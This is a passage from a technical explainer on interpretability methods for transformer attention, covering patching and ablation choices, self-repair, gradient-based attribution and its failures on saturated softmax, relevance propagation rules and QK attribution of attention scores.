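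The direct effect shows what the head wrote on this prompt, and the total effect shows what the model would have done if the head had written something else. Freezing only the later attention patterns gives a result between the two. Later heads still pass on changed values and the MLPs still respond, but the later attention patterns stay fixed. Subtracting this result from the total effect gives the part that depends on changes in those patterns, including their interaction with changed values. This takes one extra run of the model.

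### Removing a token before or after the softmax

There are two common ways to stop a head from using token C. Setting C's weight to zero after the softmax leaves A and B with their old weights of 0.665 and 0.245, and the output is 0.665. Setting C's score to $-\infty$ before the softmax makes A and B share all the weight, with 0.731 and 0.269 respectively, and the output is 0.731.

The results differ by a factor of $1/(1 - a_C)$, where $a_C$ is the removed token's weight. The factor is 1.10 for C, but it would be 20 for an attention sink with a weight of 0.95. Zeroing the weight shows how much the token contributed, while masking the score shows what the head would output if it could not attend to the token.

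In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues masked attention before the softmax, a method they call attention knockout. They gave GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". They stopped the last token from attending to certain earlier tokens, in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject later.

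Masking may exaggerate the subject's effect. When a prompt begins with its subject, blocking the subject also blocks the first token, which is often an attention sink. Gu and colleagues found that most heads in GPT-2 XL give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention weight. Blocking that token would make the softmax scale up the weights on the remaining tokens by a factor of at least 1.4 in these heads, which could disturb the prediction even if the subject contributed no information. Repeating the knockout with weights zeroed after the softmax would test this. The concern applies less to the order of the two stages, because Geva and colleagues also found that order when the subject did not begin the prompt.

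The method can also miss information that reaches the last token indirectly. Even when attention from the last token to the subject is blocked, a token between them can still attend to the subject, and the last token can attend to that token.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7) and splits its output into one term per attended token. It replaces most of these terms with averages, keeping those for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next. Because this edit comes after the softmax, the remaining terms keep their original attention weights. The edit preserved 95.2% of the head's effect.

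Descriptions of the two methods can sound identical. For example, the software library candle-mi (documented on docs.rs) sets an attention weight to 0 by masking the score before the softmax, which raises the other weights.

### A circuit that works through queries

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in which one head redirects another's attention. The paper examines how GPT-2 Small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, because "John" appears twice. On average, the model's logit for the right name was 3.56 higher than for the repeated one.

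Three Name Mover heads do most of the copying. They attend from the last token to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. The copying itself does not favour "Mary" over "John", so something else must direct the heads' attention to the right name.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find what directs the Name Movers. This method measures the effect of one head on a chosen input of another. It first stores the model's activations on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, none repeated. The model then runs on the original sentence again, with the output of the head under study taken from the other version. The method freezes the outputs of all other heads to isolate that head's effect, while MLPs and normalization recompute. This run gives the queries the Name Movers would have received if only that head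 had changed. In a last run on the original sentence, Wang and colleagues insert these queries and let everything after them recompute, including the Name Movers' attention patterns, to see what effect the queries have.

Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect through this route. Patching them moved the Name Movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". Because these heads normally inhibit attention to the subject, "John", Wang and colleagues named them S-Inhibition heads.

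The S-Inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences with different names or a different word order.

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
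| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The numbers are logit differences, so a negative one means the model gives "John" the higher logit. Position matters more, since reversing it alone changes the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for? (2023)* describes the main part of the signal as an instruction to avoid the name in first or second position.

Freezing the Name Movers' patterns would hide all of this. The S-Inhibition heads write at the last token, while the Name Movers take their values from the earlier names, so the S-Inhibition heads act through the Name Movers' queries. A query affects a head's output only through its attention weights, so with those frozen, the Name Movers would go on copying "Mary" whatever the S-Inhibition heads wrote. The frozen analysis would correctly trace the answer to the word "Mary" but wouldn't show that the second "John" influenced it.

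Freezing the pattern would, however, preserve the previous link in the circuit. There, the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy information that earlier heads have left. Wang and colleagues found that these earlier heads act mainly through the S-Inhibition heads' values, which freezing the pattern doesn't fix. Their effect on the answer is still lost, because it has to pass through the next link, which freezing removes.

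A test on new sentences supports the account. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that also repeated "Mary", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, had taken over the copying. Two Negative Name Mover heads, which normally lower the right answer's logit, also lowered it less, and one of them began to raise it.

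Such changes in later components are called self-repair when they make up for an ablation. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused it. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. In their examples, when they ablated one attention layer at the last token, a later attention layer contributed more to the predicted word's logit, and late MLP layers that had been lowering that logit lowered it less.

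Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

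Part of it needs no head or MLP to respond. Removing a head's output often makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the divisor shrinks by a factor of 1.02. The logit then changes by

$$0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21,$$

so a 2% change in the divisor makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair. Freezing attention patterns does nothing to this part, but freezing the divisors removes it.

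Copy suppression is a form of self-repair that works through attention patterns. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7, one of the two Negative Name Movers, attends to an earlier token when the model is about to repeat it, and lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", it attends to "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the indirect-object task, it attends to "Mary" because the Name Movers predict it. Without the Name Movers, that prediction is weaker, so L10H7 attends less to "Mary" and the logit recovers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of self-repair on this task. The backup heads work by a different mechanism.

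Because of the causal mask, an ablation at the last token can't change the keys or values of earlier tokens. A later head can therefore copy more from an earlier token only by giving it more weight. Apart from changes in the last token's own value, all compensation by later heads in such an experiment comes from changes in their attention patterns, and freezing those patterns would leave only the compensation from MLPs and normalization.

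On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues edited some heads' keys at "Sally" to remove the information that it was the name of an aunt or uncle, and left the values alone. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to steer roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many.

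Their explanation is that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. The frozen heads could still copy "Sally" with their original weights, so the experiment removed only the additional attention they would have given it. This is good evidence that pattern changes account for much of the compensation on this prompt. However, Kamath and colleagues report the result in a footnote and leave closer study for later, so we don't know how it varies between prompts.

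The choice of procedure also changes the conclusion. With frozen patterns, a few heads seem to control the answer, but with recomputed patterns the model can still output "Sally" without those heads. The frozen result better describes what the heads did on this prompt, but it would mislead someone who wanted to stop the behaviour by disabling them.

### Whether self-repair is a reaction

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components involved in self-repair were already opposing the ablated component, and that the ablation merely removes what they opposed. The term self-repair suggests instead that these components become active when something breaks. Copy suppression fits the paper's description, since L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary" in the intact model too.

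They tested the idea on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons' activations in steps from their value on a statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They describe each step by a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 for the original activation, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite one. If a later component contributes $E$ to the right answer, the prediction is

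$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" and $\gamma$ are constants for that component. A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises steadily as the original signal weakens. A backup that switched on only after a certain amount of damage would give a bent line instead.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

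This is strong evidence that much self-repair is already present as opposition in the intact model. It is weaker evidence for the study's broader claim, contrary to Rushing and Nanda, that self-repair has one explanation. The study selected the later components because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth, and it covered a single answer position. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the changes checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the study swapped activations for their opposites, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream as removing them does. The measurements also don't separate changes in attention weights from changes in values, so they don't show how much of the opposition a frozen pattern would preserve.

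### How the replacement affects the result

Ablating an activation means replacing it with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can be far from any normal activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Replacing both activations with their midpoint, 2, removes the difference. Setting the neuron to zero instead puts it 2 below the midpoint. On the true statement, this goes past the value for "false". On the false statement, where the activation was already 1 below the midpoint, it doubles the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove.

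An average over many prompts is closer to the midpoint, but the dose still varies between pairs of statements. In resample ablation, which uses the activation from another prompt, the dose depends on which prompt we draw.

Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had its largest direct effects. The final normalization divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it. Normalization alone caused this increase, because no head or MLP comes after that layer.

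The replacement also affects how well a circuit scores. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit of 26 heads by replacing everything outside it with averages and letting the circuit's own heads recompute their patterns, and the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They took the averages from sentences with three different names. Averages over the original sentences would still have contained the information that a name was repeated, so the score would not have tested whether the circuit could detect the repetition by itself.

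An incomplete circuit can also get a high score of this kind. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads missed the full model's logit difference by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the full circuit and the model differently, and found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders concluded in 2024 that circuit scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices in the ablation method. A circuit's score therefore means little unless we know what replaced the ablated parts and whether the remaining heads recomputed their patterns.

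### Options in circuit-tracer

The *circuit-tracer* library by Hanna and colleagues has three modes for experiments on features. The default is iterative patching, in which a changed feature can alter later features layer by layer. In constrained patching, a change affects other features only after the chosen range of layers. Direct-effects patching excludes effects that pass through other features.

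Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21 when they changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". They chose a late range so that all the features they were changing could take effect.

The three modes determine how features respond, not whether heads recompute their attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues, who introduced constrained and iterative patching, kept the patterns fixed in their own experiments. Attention may therefore stay fixed even when features can respond layer by layer. A user who finds that a feature has no effect should check whether the patterns were frozen before concluding that the feature is unimportant.

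### Which procedure answers which question

| Question | Procedure |
|---|---|
| How much did a token contribute to a head's output? | Set its weight to zero after the softmax and keep the other weights |
| What would the head do if it could not attend to that token? | Mask the token's score before the softmax |
| What did a head itself add to a logit? | Pass its output through the unembedding, with everything else frozen |
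| Does one head change where another attends? | Patch the path into the second head's queries or keys and recompute its pattern |
| What would the model do without a head? | Ablate the head and recompute everything after it |
| How much of that effect runs through later attention patterns? | Repeat the ablation with the later patterns frozen and compare |

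## Gradients through softmax and why they fail on saturated attention

Every patching experiment needs its own run of the model, which becomes impractical when there are many components to test. Kramár and colleagues point out that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has about 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and patching each one separately would take as many runs. Gradients can estimate the effects of all these patches at once, but the estimates can be badly wrong for activations that act through an attention pattern.

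### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2022. Let $L$ be the quantity we measure, such as a logit, $x$ the original prompt and $x'$ the prompt that supplies the replacement. The estimated effect of patching an activation $n$ is

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}(x).$$

The first factor is how far the patch would move the activation, and the second is how fast $L$ changes with small movements of the activation. One forward pass on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass on the original prompt gives all the gradients. These three passes give an estimate for every component in the model.

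The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between the old activation and the new one, which is often false for attention scores. Suppose token A in the three-token example has a score of 8 instead of 2, so the scores are 8, 1 and 0. The table shows what happens as A's score falls and the other two stay the same.

| Score of A | Weight of A | Output | Derivative of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
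| 8 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.0016 |
| 4 | 0.936 | 0.919 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.575 | 0.283 |
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.267 | 0.310 |
| 0 | 0.212 | 0 | 0.212 |

At a score of 8 the head is saturated, and the derivative is only 0.0016. Attribution patching therefore predicts that lowering the score by 8 changes the output by −0.013. The true change is −0.998, almost 80 times as large.

In the other direction, the method overestimates the effect. If A's score starts at 0 and rises by 8, the predicted change is +1.696 and the true change is +0.998. Overestimates do less harm because Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching only as a filter. They rank all components by their estimated effects and then actually patch the top ones, which exposes any that ranked too high but misses any that ranked far too low.

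### Missed queries and keys

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching misses in Pythia-12B. In one test, the model had to name the country for Barcelona, and the replacement activations came from a prompt about Beijing. They patched every query, key, value and head output at every position, ranked them by true effect and compared that ranking with the one from attribution patching. Attribution patching ranked many queries and keys with large effects far too low. Patching these often changed an attention weight substantially, as we would expect if saturation caused the misses.

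Their remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly and use gradients only for what comes after it. If $a_j$ are the original weights and $a_j'$ the weights after patching one query, the new estimate is

$$\hat I_{\text{fix}} = \sum_j (a_j' - a_j)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}.$$

Combining the queries from the second prompt with the keys from the first gives the new weights for all queries. A patched key affects every later query position, so its estimate sums this expression over those positions. The patch changes only one score at each position, so the log-odds formula gives the new weights without a separate softmax for every key. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

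In the example with scores 8, 1 and 0, the corrected estimate is −0.998, which is exact because the output is linear in the weights. In a real model, the estimate still treats everything after the attention weights as linear, including the softmax of every later head. The correction also applies only to patches made directly to a query or key. The estimate for a neuron in an earlier layer still uses the softmax derivative, even though that neuron can change many queries and keys.

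In Pythia-12B, the correction removed many of the misses. Kramár and colleagues tested only a few kinds of prompts and compared rankings, so the results don't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are. They also propose checking for remaining misses by patching random subsets of the low-ranked components, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among them.

### Effects that cancel

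Attribution patching can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 1.0 to a logit directly and lowers it by 0.9 through one later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The remedy, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. If the model in the example has 11 layers, dropping the layer with the indirect effect gives 1.0, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other nine gives 0.01. The result is 1.09/10 = 0.109, so the component moves up the ranking.

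GradDrop made a large difference for three of the neurons that attribution patching had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop can't separate effects that cancel inside a single head, because both pass through the same layer. The changes in C's key and value canceled this way when we patched the residual stream at C.

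Kramár and colleagues combine GradDrop with the query-key correction and call the result AtP\*. They recommend it for single pairs of prompts. For averages over many pairs, they recommend the query-key correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with the average gradient at several points between the old and new activations. As the number of points grows, this average times the total change approaches the true effect. When A's score falls from 8 to 0, the true effect is −0.998. Ten evenly spaced steps give −0.908, while a single gradient gives −0.013.

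The number of steps matters because the softmax output changes mostly within a narrow range of scores. If A's score fell from 32 to 0, the true change would be −1.000, but ten steps would give only −0.490 because just one of them is at a score where the derivative is large. Integrated gradients includes the pattern effect, which a frozen pattern omits, but combines it with the value effect in a single total.

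Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, distinguish several versions for activations inside a model. One moves only the activation under study. Another moves all the input embeddings from one prompt to the other, averages the gradient at the activation along the way, and multiplies it by the activation's total change. The second version is accurate if the activation changes at a steady rate along the path, but it can mislead if most of the change happens within a few steps.

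The second version also works for connections between components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an earlier component's output by the gradient at a later component's input. EAP-IG replaces that gradient with its average along the path.

### Relevance rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with an output, such as a logit, and distributes it backwards through the network as relevance. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. Attention needs special rules because it multiplies queries by keys, applies a softmax, and multiplies the resulting weights by values.

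Achtibat and colleagues published one set of rules, AttnLRP, in 2024. At each product, AttnLRP gives half the credit to each factor. If $R_{a_j}$ is the credit that reaches weight $a_j$, the rule for the softmax is

$$R_{s_j} = s_j\Big(R_{a_j} - a_j \sum_m R_{a_m}\Big).$$

In the three-token example, $R_{a_j}$ is $a_j v_j / 2$, so the credit for a score becomes $\tfrac12 s_j\, a_j (v_j - o)$. This is half the score times the softmax derivative that attribution patching uses. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that the softmax rule is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input.

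AttnLRP therefore has the same problem with saturation. With scores of 8, 1 and 0, half of the output's credit (0.499) goes to the attention weights, but only 0.006 reaches the scores. Arras and colleagues note that the softmax rule does not conserve credit, but say this is justifiable because a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all the scores are zero, which resembles a constant term.

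Adding the same constant to every score also changes the credit each score gets, even though the head's attention pattern and output stay the same. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, A's score gets 0.283, B's gets −0.070 and C's gets 0. Subtracting 2 from every score gives 0, −1 and −2, and A's score then gets 0, B's gets 0.070 and C's gets 0.142.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of multiplication also affects the credits. For 2 × 3 × 4, the equal split gives credits of 6, 6 and 12 if we compute (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if we compute 2 × (3 × 4).

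CP-LRP (Ali et al., 2022) treats the attention weights as constants. In a gradient calculation, this means detaching the attention pattern, as Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) note in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. Each value's credit is therefore its contribution through the frozen map, and these contributions add up to the output. But queries and keys get no credit, however much they matter.

### Relevance patching

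*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines these rules with attribution patching. Its method, relevance patching, multiplies the same activation differences used in attribution patching by gradients from a modified backward pass. This pass treats the normalization divisors and part of each activation function as constants, and halves the gradient through the products in gated MLPs. Relevance patching still requires only two forward passes and one backward pass.

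They compared the estimates with real patching on the "Mary and John" task, using 100 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. The table shows the correlations for four of the eight models.

| Model | Patched activation | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Residual stream | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Small | Attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
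| Qwen2-7B | Residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Attention outputs | 0.942 | 0.956 |

The improvements are large, but they don't show whether freezing attention helps. Jafari and colleagues list CP-LRP's attention rule as an option but did not use it in these experiments, so the gradients still passed through the softmax as usual. The gains must come from normalization and the MLPs. Jafari and colleagues also didn't patch individual queries or keys, where Kramár and colleagues had found the worst misses.

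It would be useful to repeat this test with frozen patterns, which would hide the S-Inhibition heads' effect on the Name Movers' queries.

Arora and colleagues use a version of RelP that freezes the attention patterns. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows their rules but takes the gradients on the corrupted prompt, the one with the different answer, so the frozen patterns come from that prompt. This choice can matter a lot, because the size of a value effect depends on which prompt's pattern we freeze.

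The next table applies each method to the fall in A's score from 8 to 0.

| Method | Treatment of the softmax | Estimated change (true change: −0.998) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, or RelP as Jafari and colleagues tested it | Derivative on one prompt | −0.013 |
| AttnLRP's rules, used for patching | Half that derivative | −0.006 |
| Query-key correction | Exact recomputation | −0.998 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | Average derivative along a path | −0.908 |
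| CP-LRP's rule, or RelP as Arora and colleagues use it | Derivative set to zero | 0 |

Stopping the gradient at the pattern loses very little for a saturated head, because the ordinary derivative was already almost zero. It loses more for a head whose pattern still responds to changes in the scores. If A's score starts at 2 and falls by 0.1, the derivative correctly predicts a change of about −0.028, while the frozen pattern again predicts zero.

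### How the methods compare in tests

A method that ignores attention patterns can still pass many common tests. In the "Aunt Sally" example, CP-LRP would give credit to the earlier "Sally", since a head copies from it. Deleting "Sally" should damage the prediction badly, so a deletion test would count this as a success. CP-LRP would give the first "Aunt" no credit for attracting the head's attention through the keys, but this is an error on only one of many tokens.

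You et al. compared CP-LRP with AttnLRP on BERT models they had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of reviews. They masked one token at a time and correlated the effects on the output with each method's credits. Masking a token changes the attention weights of the others, so this test includes pattern effects. CP-LRP nevertheless did much better on the SST dataset, with a correlation of 0.52 against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, which has longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

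Ignoring pattern effects can apparently be more accurate than estimating them with a poor derivative. You et al. replaced AttnLRP's rule with CP-LRP's in only some layers and found the largest gains in the middle and later layers. But even with a correlation of 0.52, CP-LRP leaves nearly three quarters of the variance in masking's effects unexplained.

The ranking depends on the measure. You et al. also removed tokens in order of their credit and measured how well this separated important tokens from unimportant ones. AttnLRP scored slightly higher on SST (0.83 against 0.79), and CP-LRP scored higher on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36).

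Arras and colleagues tested whether the methods could find the subject of a verb. In a phrase like "the secretaries near the cars", the model has to choose "have" over "has" because of "secretaries". The table shows how often the subject was among the two tokens with the most credit.

| Model | Constant patterns | AttnLRP | Gradient times input | Random credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 68.8% | 77.5% | 29.2% | 8.0% |
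| BERT large | 56.0% | 64.1% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | 73.8% | 70.5% | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 77.9% | 32.1% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0% | 88.4% | 36.5% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 37.7% | 24.1% |

Gradient times input does far worse than either relevance method and is no better than chance in GPT-2 Small. It differentiates through normalization as well as attention, so the softmax may not be the main cause of its poor results. AttnLRP does better than constant patterns in the BERT and Llama models but worse in GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain this difference between model families. AttnLRP's large lead in the Llama models may not come from attention alone, because their gated MLPs also contain products, which AttnLRP splits by its own rule.

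A method does well on this test if it finds the word that supplied the information. The test doesn't measure whether the method can explain why a head attended to "secretaries" instead of "cars", and a method that holds attention patterns constant can't explain this.

Arora and colleagues also used subject-verb agreement, but tested whole circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked MLP neurons by their estimated effects, kept the top ones and replaced the others with averages. RelP with frozen patterns needed only about 200 neurons to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly. It did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings, with one backward pass instead of ten.

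These tests were run on the original model with recomputed attention patterns, so a circuit could have failed if RelP had missed neurons that redirect attention. The circuits' success suggests that such neurons matter little for this task, or that RelP selected them for other reasons. The paired prompts usually differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, with the words in the same positions. Heads can probably attend to the same positions in both prompts, so most of the difference should pass through the values. We can't expect the same result when the relevant position depends on the content, as in retrieval.

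They also tried RelP on a benchmark with more varied tasks, including the "Mary and John" task and multiple-choice questions. The benchmark measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. RelP and plain EAP tied at 0.08, EAP-IG scored 0.10 and random circuits scored 0.74. On one multiple-choice task, plain EAP scored slightly better than RelP (0.09 against 0.11).

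Averaging gradients along a path brought no improvement, so these results show no sign that saturation badly hurts the ordinary gradient when the components are whole heads and MLPs. They are also weak evidence about freezing, because Arora and colleagues reported the best-performing of several RelP variants, and RelP differs from EAP in how it treats normalization and MLPs as well as attention.

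## Explaining attention scores by query and key features

Patching can show that a feature redirects a head's attention, but not which property of the attended token the head matched it with. To identify that property, we have to decompose the attention score. The score is bilinear in the residual streams at the query and key tokens, so if we write each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of query and key features.

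### Writing a score as a sum over pairs

A sparse autoencoder approximates the stream at each token by its active features plus a bias, a constant vector that is the same for every token. The error is whatever remains. At position $i$,

$$x_i = \sum_f z_{i,f}\, d_f + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $z_{i,f}$ is the activation of feature $f$ and $d_f$ is its direction. Inserting this at both the query and the key position gives

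$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \Big[ \sum_{f,g} z_{i,f}\, z_{j,g}\; d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g \;+\; \text{terms with a bias or an error} \Big].$$

Kamath and colleagues call this expansion QK attribution. Its terms add up exactly to the score. A pair contributes a lot only if both features are active and the head's QK circuit connects their directions. If the model normalizes the stream before the head reads it, the feature vectors are divided by the recorded divisor. With rotary encoding, a score can also depend on position, which has no feature of its own in the list.

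The next table shows an invented example for the "Aunt Sally" prompt, in which a head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". Each cell is one term of the score.

| Query side | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" | Key: "first name" | Key: bias | Key: error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 3.1 |
| Bias | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Error | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
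| Sum | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

Half of the score comes from the match between "Aunt" and the name of an aunt. The query bias and "first name" together contribute 0.8, so the head attends somewhat more to first names whatever the current token is.

### Which heads carried an edge

QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of tokens, but an edge in an attribution graph may run through many heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate head loadings, which split an edge into the amounts that each head carried. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

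$$z_s\, z_t\, \left(d_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_s\right) A^h_{ij}.$$

In the earlier example of an edge from "Digital", the contributions of two heads added up to 0.8. With a target activation of 1, their loadings are 1.2 and −0.4. An analyst would look at the first head's QK attribution to learn why the edge exists, and at the second's to learn why it isn't stronger.

This works because only one attention layer lies between the two features. Edges between transcoder features can span many layers, and the backward pass that computes them sums over all routes through the heads without listing them, so it doesn't show how much each head contributed. With twelve heads per layer, there are about 138 billion routes through ten layers.

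Kamath and colleagues solve this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, a method they call checkpointing. Every route then passes through at most one head before it reaches another set of features. They had also tried placing features on the attention outputs and replacing the attention layers with a trained substitute, but errors accumulated across layers and dominated the graphs. The drawback of checkpointing is that edges through the MLPs, which were linear with transcoders, are now nonlinear and may hold only very close to the prompt under study.

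### The aunt's name and the opposite of "petit"

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the prediction. Their QK attributions show that they search for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles in particular. The earlier intervention is evidence that they do the more specific search, since removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from these heads' keys stopped the model from repeating "Sally".

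The feature first has to reach "Sally". Kamath and colleagues traced it to heads that attend from "Sally" back to "Aunt", as the previous-token head does in the two-head account of induction. These heads' scores came mostly from "first name" features on the query side and features for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. So on this prompt, the heads seem to attend to "Aunt" because it is a title, not simply because it is the preceding token. But Kamath and colleagues left position out of their analysis, and it probably matters because the heads should match a name with the nearest title if the text contains several.

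When the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary" after an earlier "Aunt Mary Sue", two feature matches contribute to the attention score from the final "Mary" to "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after *Mary*" feature in the key, and aunt-or-uncle features in the query and key match each other. The crossed pairs, such as the query's "Mary" feature with the key's aunt-or-uncle feature, contribute little. If the head used only one direction for queries and one for keys, the crossed pairs would have to be large as well, so it must use at least two of each.

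The second case is the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, meaning 'the opposite of "small" is "', which Haiku completes with "grand". Its attribution graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large" but didn't explain why the meaning flipped. Head loadings trace these edges to a limited group of heads. "Opposite" features in the queries and "adjective" features in the keys both raise these heads' attention scores. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in the queries, the model began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

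*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found a similar division of labour in another model, which had to turn "large" into "small". Query-side features for opposition and for large quantities helped select the attended token, and the heads' OV circuits then turned the representation of "large" into that of "small".

### Choosing an answer

The original graph for the question about the end of World War II showed a head copying "B" but not why the head chose B. QK attribution traces the choice to "correct answer" features on the key side, which are active on the tokens of the option "1945". These features interact with the query-side bias, so the heads always attend somewhat to correct answers, and with features that indicate the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option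 B and added them to A or C, the model's answer changed accordingly. How the model decides that 1945 is correct remains unclear, because error terms hide most of the inputs from other tokens.

A "correct answer" feature can't fully explain how models answer multiple choice questions in general. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* points out that if the question comes after the options, the causal mask stops the option tokens from attending to the question, so their representations can't encode which option is correct. Llama 3 models could still answer such prompts. In three combinations of model and subject with over 90% accuracy in both orders, nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the answer in both orders. However, the same heads can respond to different features, so this overlap doesn't rule out that the models use a "correct answer" feature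 when the question comes first.

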